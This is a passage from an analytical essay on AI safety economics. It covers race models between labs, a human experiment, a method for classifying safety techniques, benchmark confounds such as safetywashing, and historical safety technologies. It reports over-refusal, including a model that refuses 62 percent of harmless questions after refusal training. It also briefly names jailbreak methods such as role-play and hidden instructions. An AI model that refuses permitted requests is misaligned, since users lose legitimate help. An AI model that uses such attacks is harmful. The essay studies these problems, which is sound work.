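The race that remains is much less dangerous in the short run. With *κ* = 3, firms that start on the threshold and race face a chance of disaster in the first unit of time of 53 percent at *g* = 0.5, 14 percent at *g* = 0.9 and 1.5 percent at *g* = 0.99. But the danger keeps growing, and even at *g* = 0.99 the chance of disaster reaches 78 percent after ten units of time.

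### Hidden progress and other limits

Firms can pace only if each can tell that the other is pacing, but AI companies often have more capable systems internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between developing a system and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm can use the lag to build a lead before its rival reacts. If the lag is long enough, the temptation to do this can destroy the pacing equilibrium in the middle region. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

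Faster safety progress also lets pacing survive longer lags. With the constant risk of 0.3, pacing survives a lag of up to 0.31 units of time when *g* is 0.8, and up to 0.94 when *g* is 0.84. From *g* = 0.85, it survives a lag of any length. Modestly faster safety research can therefore substitute for a good deal of transparency.

Firms in this model cannot influence safety progress. OpenAI, however, spent its two-week pause in 2026 improving its safeguards. Such work would raise *g* during a pause and make pausing more attractive. But a pause could slow safety researchers down if they need the most capable systems for their experiments. The model also assumes that both firms know exactly where the threshold is, which no real developer does.

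A rising threshold most resembles cheaper safety, because the firms give up less capability to stay safe. But the threshold could also rise because more effective methods make it possible to secure a system that no amount of spending could have made safe before. The model can't distinguish the two, because its firms never pay for precautions. It also leaves out faults that remain below the threshold.

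The example also leaves out performance-enhancing safety, because profits in it don't depend on safety, but an extension can approximate the effect. Suppose a technique makes customers value each advance in capability more, raising *α* from 2 to 2.6. At *g* = 0.8 and a risk of 0.3, racing is again the only equilibrium. If the technique also speeds up safety progress, raising *g* to just above 0.81, pacing becomes possible again.

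### Safety knowledge that builds up month by month

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* replaces the threshold with a stock of safety knowledge, *S*. Three labs go through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In each month the danger from a lab's system is

$$\lambda = (h + k\,v)\,e^{-S}$$

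Here *h* is the danger of having a system of the current capability, *v* is the speed at which capability grows, and *k* is the danger of each step up in capability. Both dangers shrink as *S* grows. In the main scenario, a year of safety research with 5 percent of compute adds 1.03 to *S*, which multiplies the danger at every later capability level by *e*^(−1.03), or about 0.36. A second year lowers the factor to 0.13.

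Slowing capability research lets a lab reach each capability level with more safety knowledge, but it also exposes the lab to the danger at that level for longer. Each lab weighs the net reduction in danger against what it would lose from a month's delay. In the main scenario, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the industry's *cumulative hazard*, the total danger over the whole period, by at least 0.083. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the labs would accept a month that reduced it by only 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from the fear of losing the commercial prize.

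More productive safety research can make the labs speed up or slow down. The table shows what Gan found after changing only the amount of knowledge that safety research adds each month. Risk is the chance of catastrophe over the whole period.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs keep 50 percent of compute on capability research | Share the racing labs choose | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
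| 0.75 times the main scenario | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| Main scenario | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

When safety research is unproductive, a month's delay adds little knowledge and prolongs the danger, so the labs hurry. Raising productivity from 0.75 to 1 makes waiting worthwhile and slows the race, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Raising it further speeds the race again, because safety knowledge has already removed much of the danger that a delay could reduce. The risk falls in every row, but in the last three rows the labs' faster pace offsets part of the safety gain.

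Labs respond similarly when they must spend a higher share of their compute on safety. Suppose every lab must spend 25 percent instead of 5 percent. If the labs kept capability research at 50 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 46 percent, according to a calculation with Gan's equations. Instead, they put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, leaving none for customers, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. If a common rule also set their research shares, the risk would fall to 4.1 percent.

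The rule on research shares accounts for most of the reduction in risk. With safety still at 5 percent of compute, the rule lowers the risk to 5.8 percent by cutting capability research to 0.06 percent of compute and lengthening the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months. Gan uses the 25 percent figures to estimate the potential effect of the safety audits in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September 2026.

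### Where the numbers come from

These percentages describe a scenario and are not measurements. The 75 percent risk, the 18-month takeoff and the 40 percent risk under strict regulation come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assigned the 40 percent risk to a 12-month pause. The factor of 0.36 was set to make the model match that risk, so it isn't evidence about how productive safety research is. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and chose the strength of the contest to fit that assumption.

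The conclusions about pace are more robust than the levels of risk, but they also have limits. Gan repeated the calculation with a risk of 25 percent at full speed. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, so the race adds about 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the original calculation. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, labs don't choose the assumed 50 percent, however strong the contest is. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although these aren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff.

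In this model, more productive safety research counts as cheaper safety, because the same compute provides more protection. An imposed safety share increases spending without improving technique. The model has no safety ceiling, since enough knowledge can bring the danger arbitrarily close to zero. It can't represent safety that improves performance either, because the labs' payoffs don't include revenue from customers.

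If some faults are beyond the reach of safety research, the effect of this ceiling on pace depends on the kind of danger they pose. If the faults add a fixed risk to each step up in capability, speed makes no difference to that risk, and removing them wouldn't change how fast labs go. If they add 0.01 to the cumulative hazard in every month of the takeoff period, labs have a reason to get through it quickly. A racing lab would then take another month only if that month removed at least 0.093 of the other hazard, instead of 0.083. More effective safety research that fixed these faults would therefore slow the race slightly, as well as making it safer.

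### More resources, and more rivals

In Gan's model, the number of rivals changes the pace more than most of the safety improvements do. Two racing labs put 11 percent of compute into capability research and face a 53 percent risk, while four labs put in 95 percent and face an 81 percent risk.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding firms also shifts more of the industry's resources to speed. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

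Below that same number of firms, extra resources per firm lower the risk, because each firm can spend some of them on safety. Above it, extra resources raise the risk. Dziuda, one of the economists, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capability.

The result is about resources rather than techniques. As with cheaper compute, it applies only loosely to cost reductions, so their turning point may be in a different place. It doesn't cover higher ceilings on safety or safety that customers pay for.

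### A race between people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant, and in every round both chose safe or unsafe development.

A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more per round, whatever the rival did. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level. But a winner could lose everything. The probability of this was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe.

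These rules make caution hard to sustain. In a nine-round game with a 90 percent maximum, two players who always choose safe get 59 points each, while two who always choose unsafe get 6.8 on average. But a player who makes a single unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses safe wins the prize and gets about 99 on average.

The researchers had announced two predictions in advance, and neither held. Players were no more careful with a 90 percent maximum than with a 60 percent one, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In later analyses of 2,888 choices, the odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe in the previous round.

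The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each extra step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the researchers left out first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe choice, a bigger lead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the idea that rivals copy each other's risks than to the idea that players who fall behind gamble.

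The three groups also offer a small test of risk compensation, since a lower maximum makes fast development safer. Players behaved the same at 60 percent as at 90 percent, so they kept the whole safety gain. At 10 percent they seem to have chosen the unsafe option more often, judging by the statistical tests, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite result. To cancel the gain from 60 to 10 percent, they would have had to choose it six times as often. Anyone who chose it in more than a sixth of rounds at 60 percent couldn't do that, and unsafe choices were common in every group.

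The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers added the 10 percent group months later, after seeing the first results. Also, the risk affected only the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would also hurt rivals and bystanders.

A lower maximum works like the cost reduction in Trammell's model. The experiment did not test more effective safety, because a player who always chose the safe option already faced no risk. It also did not test safety that improves performance, because the safe option was always slower and paid less. Another version could test whether people give up a commercial gain to keep pace with a rival, by making the safe option pay more in each round but still move the player forward more slowly.

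## How to tell which kind a technique is

Models of competition between developers assume we know whether a technique changes the cost of safety, the maximum achievable safety or the product's performance. Papers on real techniques report test scores, which often don't show which of the three has changed.

### A procedure and an invented example

The definitions of the three kinds suggest a way to find out:

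1. Choose one model and one threat, such as people asking a chatbot for help with a weapon, and keep both the same throughout.
2. Test the model with no protection at all.
3. Run the existing method at several levels of cost, including some far above what anyone would normally pay, and record how many harmful requests get through at each. Then do the same with the new technique.
4. Give every version the same ordinary tasks and record how many it solves.

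Three numbers then describe the technique: the change in cost at a chosen safety level, the change in the highest safety level reached regardless of cost, and the change in performance on ordinary tasks.

In this invented example, a model solves 70 percent of its tasks both without a safeguard and with the old one. The old safeguard lets through 10 percent of harmful requests when it uses 5 percent extra compute and 4 percent when it uses 20 percent extra. The rate never falls below 3 percent, however much compute is added. Technique A lets through 4 percent with only 8 percent extra compute. Technique B also needs 20 percent extra compute to reach 4 percent, but with 40 percent extra it lets through only 1 percent. Technique C stops as many harmful requests as the old safeguard at every level of compute, and the model solves 74 percent of its tasks.

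| Technique | Change in extra compute needed to let through 4% | Change in the lowest rate reached | Change in tasks solved | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 points | none | none | Cost reduction |
| B | none | −2 points | none | Effectiveness gain |
| C | none | none | +4 points | Performance-enhancing safety |

B can be classified as an effectiveness gain only because the testers also ran the old safeguard at 40 percent extra compute and above. If they had stopped at 20 percent, they couldn't have told whether the old safeguard would reach 1 percent with more compute. Anthropic's comparison of its jailbreak classifiers left the same question open.

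Testing at a single safety level can also mislead. Suppose B needs 15 percent extra compute to limit the harmful requests that get through to 10 percent, while the old safeguard needs only 5 percent extra compute. A developer who accepts a 10 percent rate would be worse off with B, even though only B can get the rate below 3 percent.

To classify C, the testers also need results from the unprotected model. Suppose the old safeguard had cut the share of tasks solved from 70 to 64 percent, and C brought it back to 69. C would be cheaper safety, because the model would do better than with the old safeguard but still 1 point worse than with none. A developer with no interest in safety would adopt C only if it took the model above 70 percent. The published comparison of GPT-5's safety training with older refusal training didn't include an unprotected model, so it couldn't show whether safety training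 as a whole raises or lowers performance.

### What counts as cost

The example counted only compute, which is the easiest to measure. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* also counts the work of developing a technique, the delay before release and the abilities a model loses. Its very rough guess is that developing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3 itself. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, and later models needed about three because the team could reuse data and code.

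The essay also suggests a way to measure lost ability as extra compute. If the safer model matches the original only when it writes two answers and keeps the better one, it needs twice the compute, a tax of 100 percent. For a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the essay gives a tax of 40 percent. By the same rule, the figure should be 30 percent, because the original model also writes one answer per task, so only three of the four are extra.

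The list of costs should also include staff time spent running a safeguard after release and harmless requests wrongly refused because of it. Leaving out one item can change a technique's classification. Suppose the company in the example spends $30 million a year on compute and earns $100 million. Technique A saves it 12 percent of the compute bill, or $3.6 million. If A also makes the model refuse an extra 4 in every 100 harmless requests, and revenue falls in proportion, the company loses $4 million in revenue, so A is a more expensive way to reach the same level of safety.

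Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *ThinkSafe*. They trained Qwen3 models on DirectRefusal, the set of short stock refusals that Huang and colleagues had built for *Safety Tax*. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, harmful answers on one test fell from 36 to 6 percent, while average reasoning accuracy fell only from 64.9 to 64.0 percent. The larger loss was in helpfulness, as the model now refused 62 percent of a set of harmless questions, up from 1 percent. When Lee and colleagues averaged the rate of wrongful refusals with the rates of harmful answers on three tests, the trained model scored very slightly worse than the untrained one.

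In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 tests of capability and safety. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones, so a test of refusals alone rewards a developer for making its model more cautious about everything.

Leaving out a benefit can cause the opposite mistake. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, although mixing some of the original training text into its later training removed most of the loss. On those tests, its training looks like a safety tax, but most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to original models of similar size. Human raters even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 prompted with worked examples. The training was a large improvement for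 customers, so the tasks in step 4 should resemble what customers pay for.

### Safety scores that track capability

Step 1 keeps the model fixed because a more capable model often gets better safety scores without any safety technique. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread. They then found the weighting of the tests that best separated the models (the first principal component) and used each model's weighted total as its capability score. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the models' results.

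Next they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, scored so that higher meant safer. They then calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A value of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues called anything below 0.4 low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average.

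| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | It shows fewer stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | It resists the attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
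| WMDP | It knows little that would help with weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. A company can raise its score on these tests by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. On the last two tests in the table, more capable models did clearly worse.

Their clearest illustration concerns *calibration*, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast. One common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. If *c* is the model's confidence and *a* is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, the score is the sum of two averages:

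$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\big[(a-c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[a(1-a)\big]$$

The first average is the calibration error, and the second depends only on accuracy. A model that is always 70 percent confident and right 70 percent of the time has no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.21. A model that is always 95 percent confident and right 95 percent of the time also has no calibration error, but its Brier score is about 0.05. Both models report their uncertainty accurately, and the second scores four times better because it is right more often. Across the chat models, the ranking by Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while the ranking by calibration error alone correlated at 0.20.

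The Brier score may still be a fair way to compare two calibration methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this but don't trust researchers to keep the model fixed. Early work on image recognition used measures that corrected for capability, but follow-up papers gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues recommend choosing tests whose scores aren't driven by capability, and reporting each new test's correlation with capability.

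Ren and colleagues count a technique as safety progress only if it improves safety disproportionately. That rule is hard to apply to performance-enhancing safety, which improves the product too. The solution is to measure safety and performance with tests that don't track the same ability. If a technique makes a fixed model better at both resisting jailbreaks and coding, greater capability alone is an unlikely explanation, because more capable models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. If the technique raises scores on MT-Bench and on coding, both gains may reflect the same improvement in capability.

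Desai and colleagues found that some of these problems persist. Models' rankings on ethics and bias tests still matched their rankings on capability tests more closely than they matched each other. They looked closely at BBQ, often the only bias test in the reports companies publish with new models. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. The main findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

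For agents, the choice of metric matters as much as the choice of test. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its headline score, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record. A program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

where *π* is the share of records that really are unsafe. In R-Judge that share is 52.7 percent, so the program gets 0.69, more than five of the 21 real models. The link with capability also depends on the metric. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated with a general knowledge test at 0.71, while the share of harmless records that a model recognised correlated at only 0.16.

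Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off that disappeared when they looked at more models. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless records seemed to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Results from a handful of models are therefore weak evidence of a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

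Studies of newer models conflict on whether more capable models are safer. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test built on human-rights scenarios, found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 but lowered the average harm-avoidance score by 0.09. Newer Gemini models gained about 0.6 in capability and 0.11 or less in harm avoidance. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer over long tasks, found that stronger models were generally safer. But it excluded runs in which the agent failed the task, and the link was clearest among proprietary models, which may also have had more safety training.

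Many agent tests don't provide the data needed for step 4. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 24 measure only safety, so an agent that does nothing can look very safe on them.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

*Safety Tax*, from 2025, kept the model fixed and measured ordinary ability alongside safety. In its main experiment, training on short refusals removed nearly all harmful answers but halved reasoning accuracy. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two other 32-billion-parameter models, using graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 55.6 to 40.4 percent in one and from 49.5 to 34.9 percent in the other. The model all three were built from had scored 40.4 percent before reasoning training, so on this test the refusal training erased everything that reasoning training had added.

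The same paper has another case where leaving out one measure changes which technique looks better. Training on refusals with long reasoning took 15 minutes, against 10 for short refusals, and left far more harmful answers. The short refusals are therefore better on compute and safety. The long ones are better only on reasoning, where scores fell 7 points instead of 31.

Huang and colleagues trained their models only by having them imitate examples, and say their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. A survey later that year, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), went further and defined the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. It reported that known remedies shrink the loss but leave a little of it. That definition rules out techniques with no tax before anyone has measured them.

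Several studies from 2026 report smaller losses. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* is based on the hypothesis that refusals written by another model clash with the trained model's usual style. Its method has the model rewrite the refusals in its own words, keeps the original wherever the rewrite is bad, and trains the model on the result. The researchers tested this with three sets of refusals on a 7-billion-parameter model whose reasoning accuracy averaged 57.8 percent. With one set, R1-ACT, accuracy fell to 21.1 percent after training on the original refusals and to 42.3 percent after training on the rewritten ones. Both versions answered safely 98.4 percent of the time on average over three tests. The rewriting reduced the loss from 36.7 points to 15.5 at the same measured safety, so it counts as cheaper safety by the procedure above.

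With DirectRefusal, rewriting raised accuracy from 18.5 to 48.7 percent but lowered the average safety score from 99.5 to 96.3, so part of the accuracy gain may come from a small loss of safety. Safety results also varied by test. On a fourth safety test, models trained on R1-ACT gave harmful answers to 40 percent of the questions, with or without rewriting, while those trained on DirectRefusal did so for less than 2 percent.

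Lee and colleagues train models on refusals the models write themselves, using none from outside sources. In a note before each harmful request, they tell the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. A separate safety model discards any unsafe answers, and the original model trains on the remaining refusals together with its own normal answers to harmless requests. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, harmful answers fell by 22 to 27 points on each of three tests, wrongful refusals rose from 1.2 to 2 percent, and reasoning accuracy fell by half a point. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reasoning accuracy fell by 1 point, and the whole procedure took about a seventh as long as a reinforcement-learning method that gave similar reasoning accuracy but less safety.

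*SAVeR²* reports no loss at all. If outside tests confirm this, the survey's definition is wrong.

The three studies that trained models on DirectRefusal found very different losses. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3 models, and the other two studies used s1.1 models.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy before | After | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 45.0% | 40.6% | 4.3 |
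| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 64.9% | 64.0% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 74.5% | 74.3% | 0.2 |
| s1.1, 7 billion | 57.8% | 18.5% | 39.3 |
| s1.1, 32 billion | 63.4% | 32.5% | 30.9 |

Within each family, the larger models lost less, which fits Bai and colleagues' finding that alignment training hurts small models most. But the largest Qwen3 model here lost almost nothing, while an s1.1 model eight times its size lost 31 points. The studies used different mixes of reasoning tests. Lee and colleagues also report adjusting only a small set of added parameters, while the other two studies retrained the whole model, and this may explain much of the gap. So a result for one model may not hold for another, even when the training data is the same.

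### What the three numbers leave out

A measured safety ceiling is only the best result against the attacks that testers have tried so far. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded on 32 models and found that role-play, instructions hidden in other text and automated searches for adversarial wording worked best. A safeguard that stops every role-play attack may do badly against the other two. In the invented example, B's measured ceiling would turn out to be too high if someone found a phrasing that beat B but not the old safeguard.

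The number of attempts matters too. With 100 harmful requests, the difference between letting through 3 percent and 1 percent is two answers, which could easily be luck. With 1,000 requests, it is 30 answers against 10, which is very unlikely to be luck. Even if none of 300 random attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 percent, and real attackers don't choose their attempts at random.

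The measured ceiling for the old method can also be too low, because the testers may have set the method up badly or nobody may yet have thought of a better way to use it. A technique that looks like an effectiveness gain could then turn out to be a cost reduction, if someone later gets the old method to the same level by spending more.

The procedure holds the model fixed, so it doesn't measure how developers respond to a technique, such as by building a more capable model. Testers can partly address this by repeating all four steps on a more capable model. If technique A saves compute on today's model but not on the next one, a developer has less reason to rush to build the next one. The response also depends on how close the developer is to its capability limit and how much it fears its rivals, which a test of the model can't measure.

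## Brakes, miners' lamps and flight instruments

Testing a safety technique on a fixed model takes weeks, but people may take years to respond to it. The histories of railways, coal mines, aircraft and cars are long enough to include such responses. In each, an invention made a dangerous activity safer, and people could then do it faster, more often or in worse conditions.

There are two ways to measure the result. *Risk per use* is, for example, the chance of harm on one flight or the number of deaths per ton of coal. *Total harm* is that risk multiplied by the amount of use. If an invention halves the risk of a journey but people make three times as many journeys, deaths rise by 50 percent even though each journey is safer.

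### Railway brakes and couplers

Brakemen on American freight trains in the 1880s joined cars by stepping between them as they moved, guiding an iron link into place and dropping a pin through it. They also rode on top of the train to work the brakes on each car. Two inventions removed most of this work. Ely Janney's automatic coupler locked when two cars met, and George Westinghouse's air brake let the engineer stop the whole train from the locomotive. Compressed air in a pipe along the train held the brakes off, and releasing some of it put them on. If the train broke in two, the air escaped and the brakes came on by themselves.

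The air brake was a safety device that improved performance. Webb, in *The Economics of Railroad Construction*, considered very heavy freight trains "absolutely unsafe" without it at almost any speed. The coupler mainly protected the men who coupled the cars, although Webb adds that the link and pin it replaced was also too weak for the heavier cars of his day.

Even so, the railways were slow to put air brakes on freight trains. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984) reports that in 1889, 95 percent of passenger cars had automatic air brakes but less than 8 percent of freight cars did. Freight cars travelled over many companies' lines, so a company that fitted air brakes gained little when its cars ran in trains full of other companies' cars without them. On long trains the brakes also gripped at the front well before the rear, which caused violent shocks. Westinghouse solved that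 in 1887 with a wider pipe and a new valve. Managers still disagreed about how much faster trains would earn them. The economist Albert Fishlow later found that air brakes had added much less to productivity than steel rails.

In 1893, the U.S. Congress' *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* required train brakes and automatic couplers on interstate railways from January 1898. Regulators then granted extensions, and the law took full effect only in August 1900, according to McDonald's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993). By Webb's figures, the share of cars and locomotives with train brakes rose from under 12 percent in 1889 to over 98 percent in 1910, and the share with automatic couplers rose from under 8 percent to 99.3 percent.

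McDonald also gives the yearly casualties from coupling and uncoupling. The rates in the table are calculated from those figures.

| Year | Trainmen employed | Killed | Killed per 1,000 | Injured | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 1.73 | 8,753 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 1.13 | 5,539 | 34.6 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 141 | 0.63 | 2,457 | 10.9 |
| 1907 | 317,808 | 272 | 0.86 | 4,062 | 12.8 |
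| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 0.70 | 3,116 | 11.1 |

From 1893 to 1908 the workforce grew by 57 percent, yet coupling deaths fell by 36 percent and injuries by 64 percent. But starting from 1893 makes the improvement look larger. The drop in the following year was probably too fast for new equipment to explain, and a depression had just begun. Coupling deaths per 1,000 trainmen fell by 59 percent measured from 1893, but by 38 percent measured from 1894. The rise after 1902 is harder to explain. A trade journal of the time suggested that railways had started reporting accidents better.

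The record is less encouraging when it includes every cause of death. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* gives the death rate of American trainmen as 8.52 per 1,000 in 1889, 6.45 in 1895 and 7.35 in 1901. Between 1895 and 1901, the death rate from coupling and braking combined fell by 0.83 per 1,000, while the rate from all other causes rose by 1.73.

Heavier and faster trains may account for part of that rise, which would make it a case of risk compensation, but I doubt they account for most of it. The country was in a depression in 1895 and had recovered by 1901, and Aldrich notes that safety got worse in booms, when companies worked the railways to the limit and hired many new men. Richards observed in *Railroad Accidents* that the number of accidents depends more on the density of traffic than on the length of track. We can't use these totals to separate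 the effect of busier lines from the effect of better brakes.

### The miner's lamp

In May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead in north-east England, killed 92 men and boys. Explosions had become more common since the late eighteenth century because miners were digging deeper seams, according to the Pitt Rivers Museum. Coal gives off methane, which miners called firedamp, and the flames they used for light could ignite it.

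The disaster led a local society to ask the chemist Humphry Davy for help (James, 2015, *Safety Underground*). Late in 1815 Davy found that he could safely enclose a flame in a cylinder of fine wire gauze. Air and gas passed through, but the metal absorbed so much heat that the flame couldn't ignite the gas outside. The lamp worked when Davy's allies tried it at Hebburn colliery in January 1816. George Stephenson, the engineer at another colliery, had developed his own safety lamp at about the same time.

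For mine owners, the lamp made safety more effective. *A Few Words on the Nature and Utility*, an instruction book for miners from the Royal Commission on Children in the Mines (c. 1842), calls gas "an almost insurmountable obstacle" to working many collieries before the lamp. With it, owners could open seams they had left alone. They correspond to the lab in Trammell's model that deploys nothing until research raises the safety ceiling far enough. The miners had to buy the lamps, which gave worse light than candles.

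Within twenty years, people disputed whether the lamp saved lives. A committee of the House of Commons reported in 1835 that explosions and other accidents in Durham and Northumberland had killed 447 people in the eighteen years before the lamp and 538 in the eighteen years after it. The committee attributed the increase to the mines producing much more coal, some of it from seams too gassy to work before. That year an explosion killed 102 men and boys at Wallsend, in a seam that nobody could work without the lamp.

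James, however, finds that deaths per million tons of coal in the same coalfield rose steeply until 1815 and then fell steeply. Both accounts can be right. If output grew by more than 20 percent, total deaths could rise by 20 percent while deaths per ton fell.

Not all the extra deaths came from opening new seams, though. Parliament's investigators found at least two other causes:

- A single broken wire made the gauze useless, and even a sound lamp could ignite gas in a strong draught. Miners who trusted it too much died as a result. They were like the lab that believes a technique has doubled its safety when it has done nothing.
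- Owners who relied on the lamp neglected ventilation, which a committee in 1852 considered the better protection. This is a case of crowding out.

Many mines were still using the old designs decades later. Science Museum Group's *Safety lamp* explains that a Royal Commission, which sat from 1879 to 1886, stressed how unsafe these lamps were.

Better lamps and mechanical fans eventually reduced the risk. In *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, Murray and Silvestre found that fatal accident risk fell by 50 to 75 percent in every major European coal country except Prussia, even though mines got deeper and output grew sevenfold. In 1851, for example, the Belgian government required gassy mines to use a lamp that tolerated moving air.

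In French coal mines, each miner's risk fell while total harm barely changed. In 1885, 169 miners died in accidents, 42 of them in gas explosions. By the turn of the century there were two thirds more miners and about the same number of deaths, so each miner's risk had fallen by about 40 percent. Deaths from gas explosions had fallen by three quarters.

Better lamps did nothing about the danger of coal dust. Two leading French scientists had wrongly concluded that coal dust couldn't explode unless gas was present, and their reputations misdirected French research for decades. In 1906 an explosion at Courrières killed 1,099 miners. Money spent on gas protection could not have raised the maximum achievable level of safety against dust, because nobody in charge thought dust was a separate danger.

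### Flying without seeing the ground

A pilot in thick cloud can't feel which way is up. The balance organs of the inner ear stop registering a long, steady turn, so an aircraft can bank and descend while its pilot believes it is level. In the 1920s pilots who flew into cloud often lost control this way, and even great skill didn't always save them.

On 24 September 1929 the American army pilot James Doolittle took off, flew a short course and landed at Mitchel Field on Long Island with a hood over his cockpit. A second pilot flew with him in case something went wrong. Doolittle used a gyroscope that showed the horizon, another that held a direction, a sensitive altimeter and a radio beam that led to the runway. These instruments made safety more effective, because no amount of care had made blind flight safe before. They also improved performance, because an airline that can fly in bad weather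 can keep to a timetable. In January 1938 an American airliner on a scheduled flight landed by instruments in a snowstorm at Pittsburgh. Airlines in the United States carried about 450,000 passengers in 1934 and 1.2 million in 1938.

Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's worldwide risk of dying, per boarding, fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. Passenger numbers grew about 14-fold between 1970 and 2019, from roughly 310 million to 4.5 billion. Multiplying risk by traffic gives close to 900 deaths a year at the start and a little over 300 at the end, so total deaths also fell.

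Flight instruments deserve only part of the credit. Jet engines, radar, ground-proximity warnings and better crew training all came after Doolittle's flight, and the calculation starts almost forty years after it. During those forty years, worldwide airline deaths rose as flying spread, and they peaked in the early 1970s. As in coal mining, total harm rose while people took up the newly possible activity, then fell once safety improved faster than traffic grew.

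### Antilock brakes in Munich taxis

An antilock braking system (ABS) releases and reapplies a car's brakes many times a second, so the wheels keep turning and the driver can still steer. Few drivers could do this with the pedal in an emergency. In the 1980s the psychologists Karl-Martin Aschenbrenner and Bernhard Biehl studied how taxi drivers behaved with ABS.

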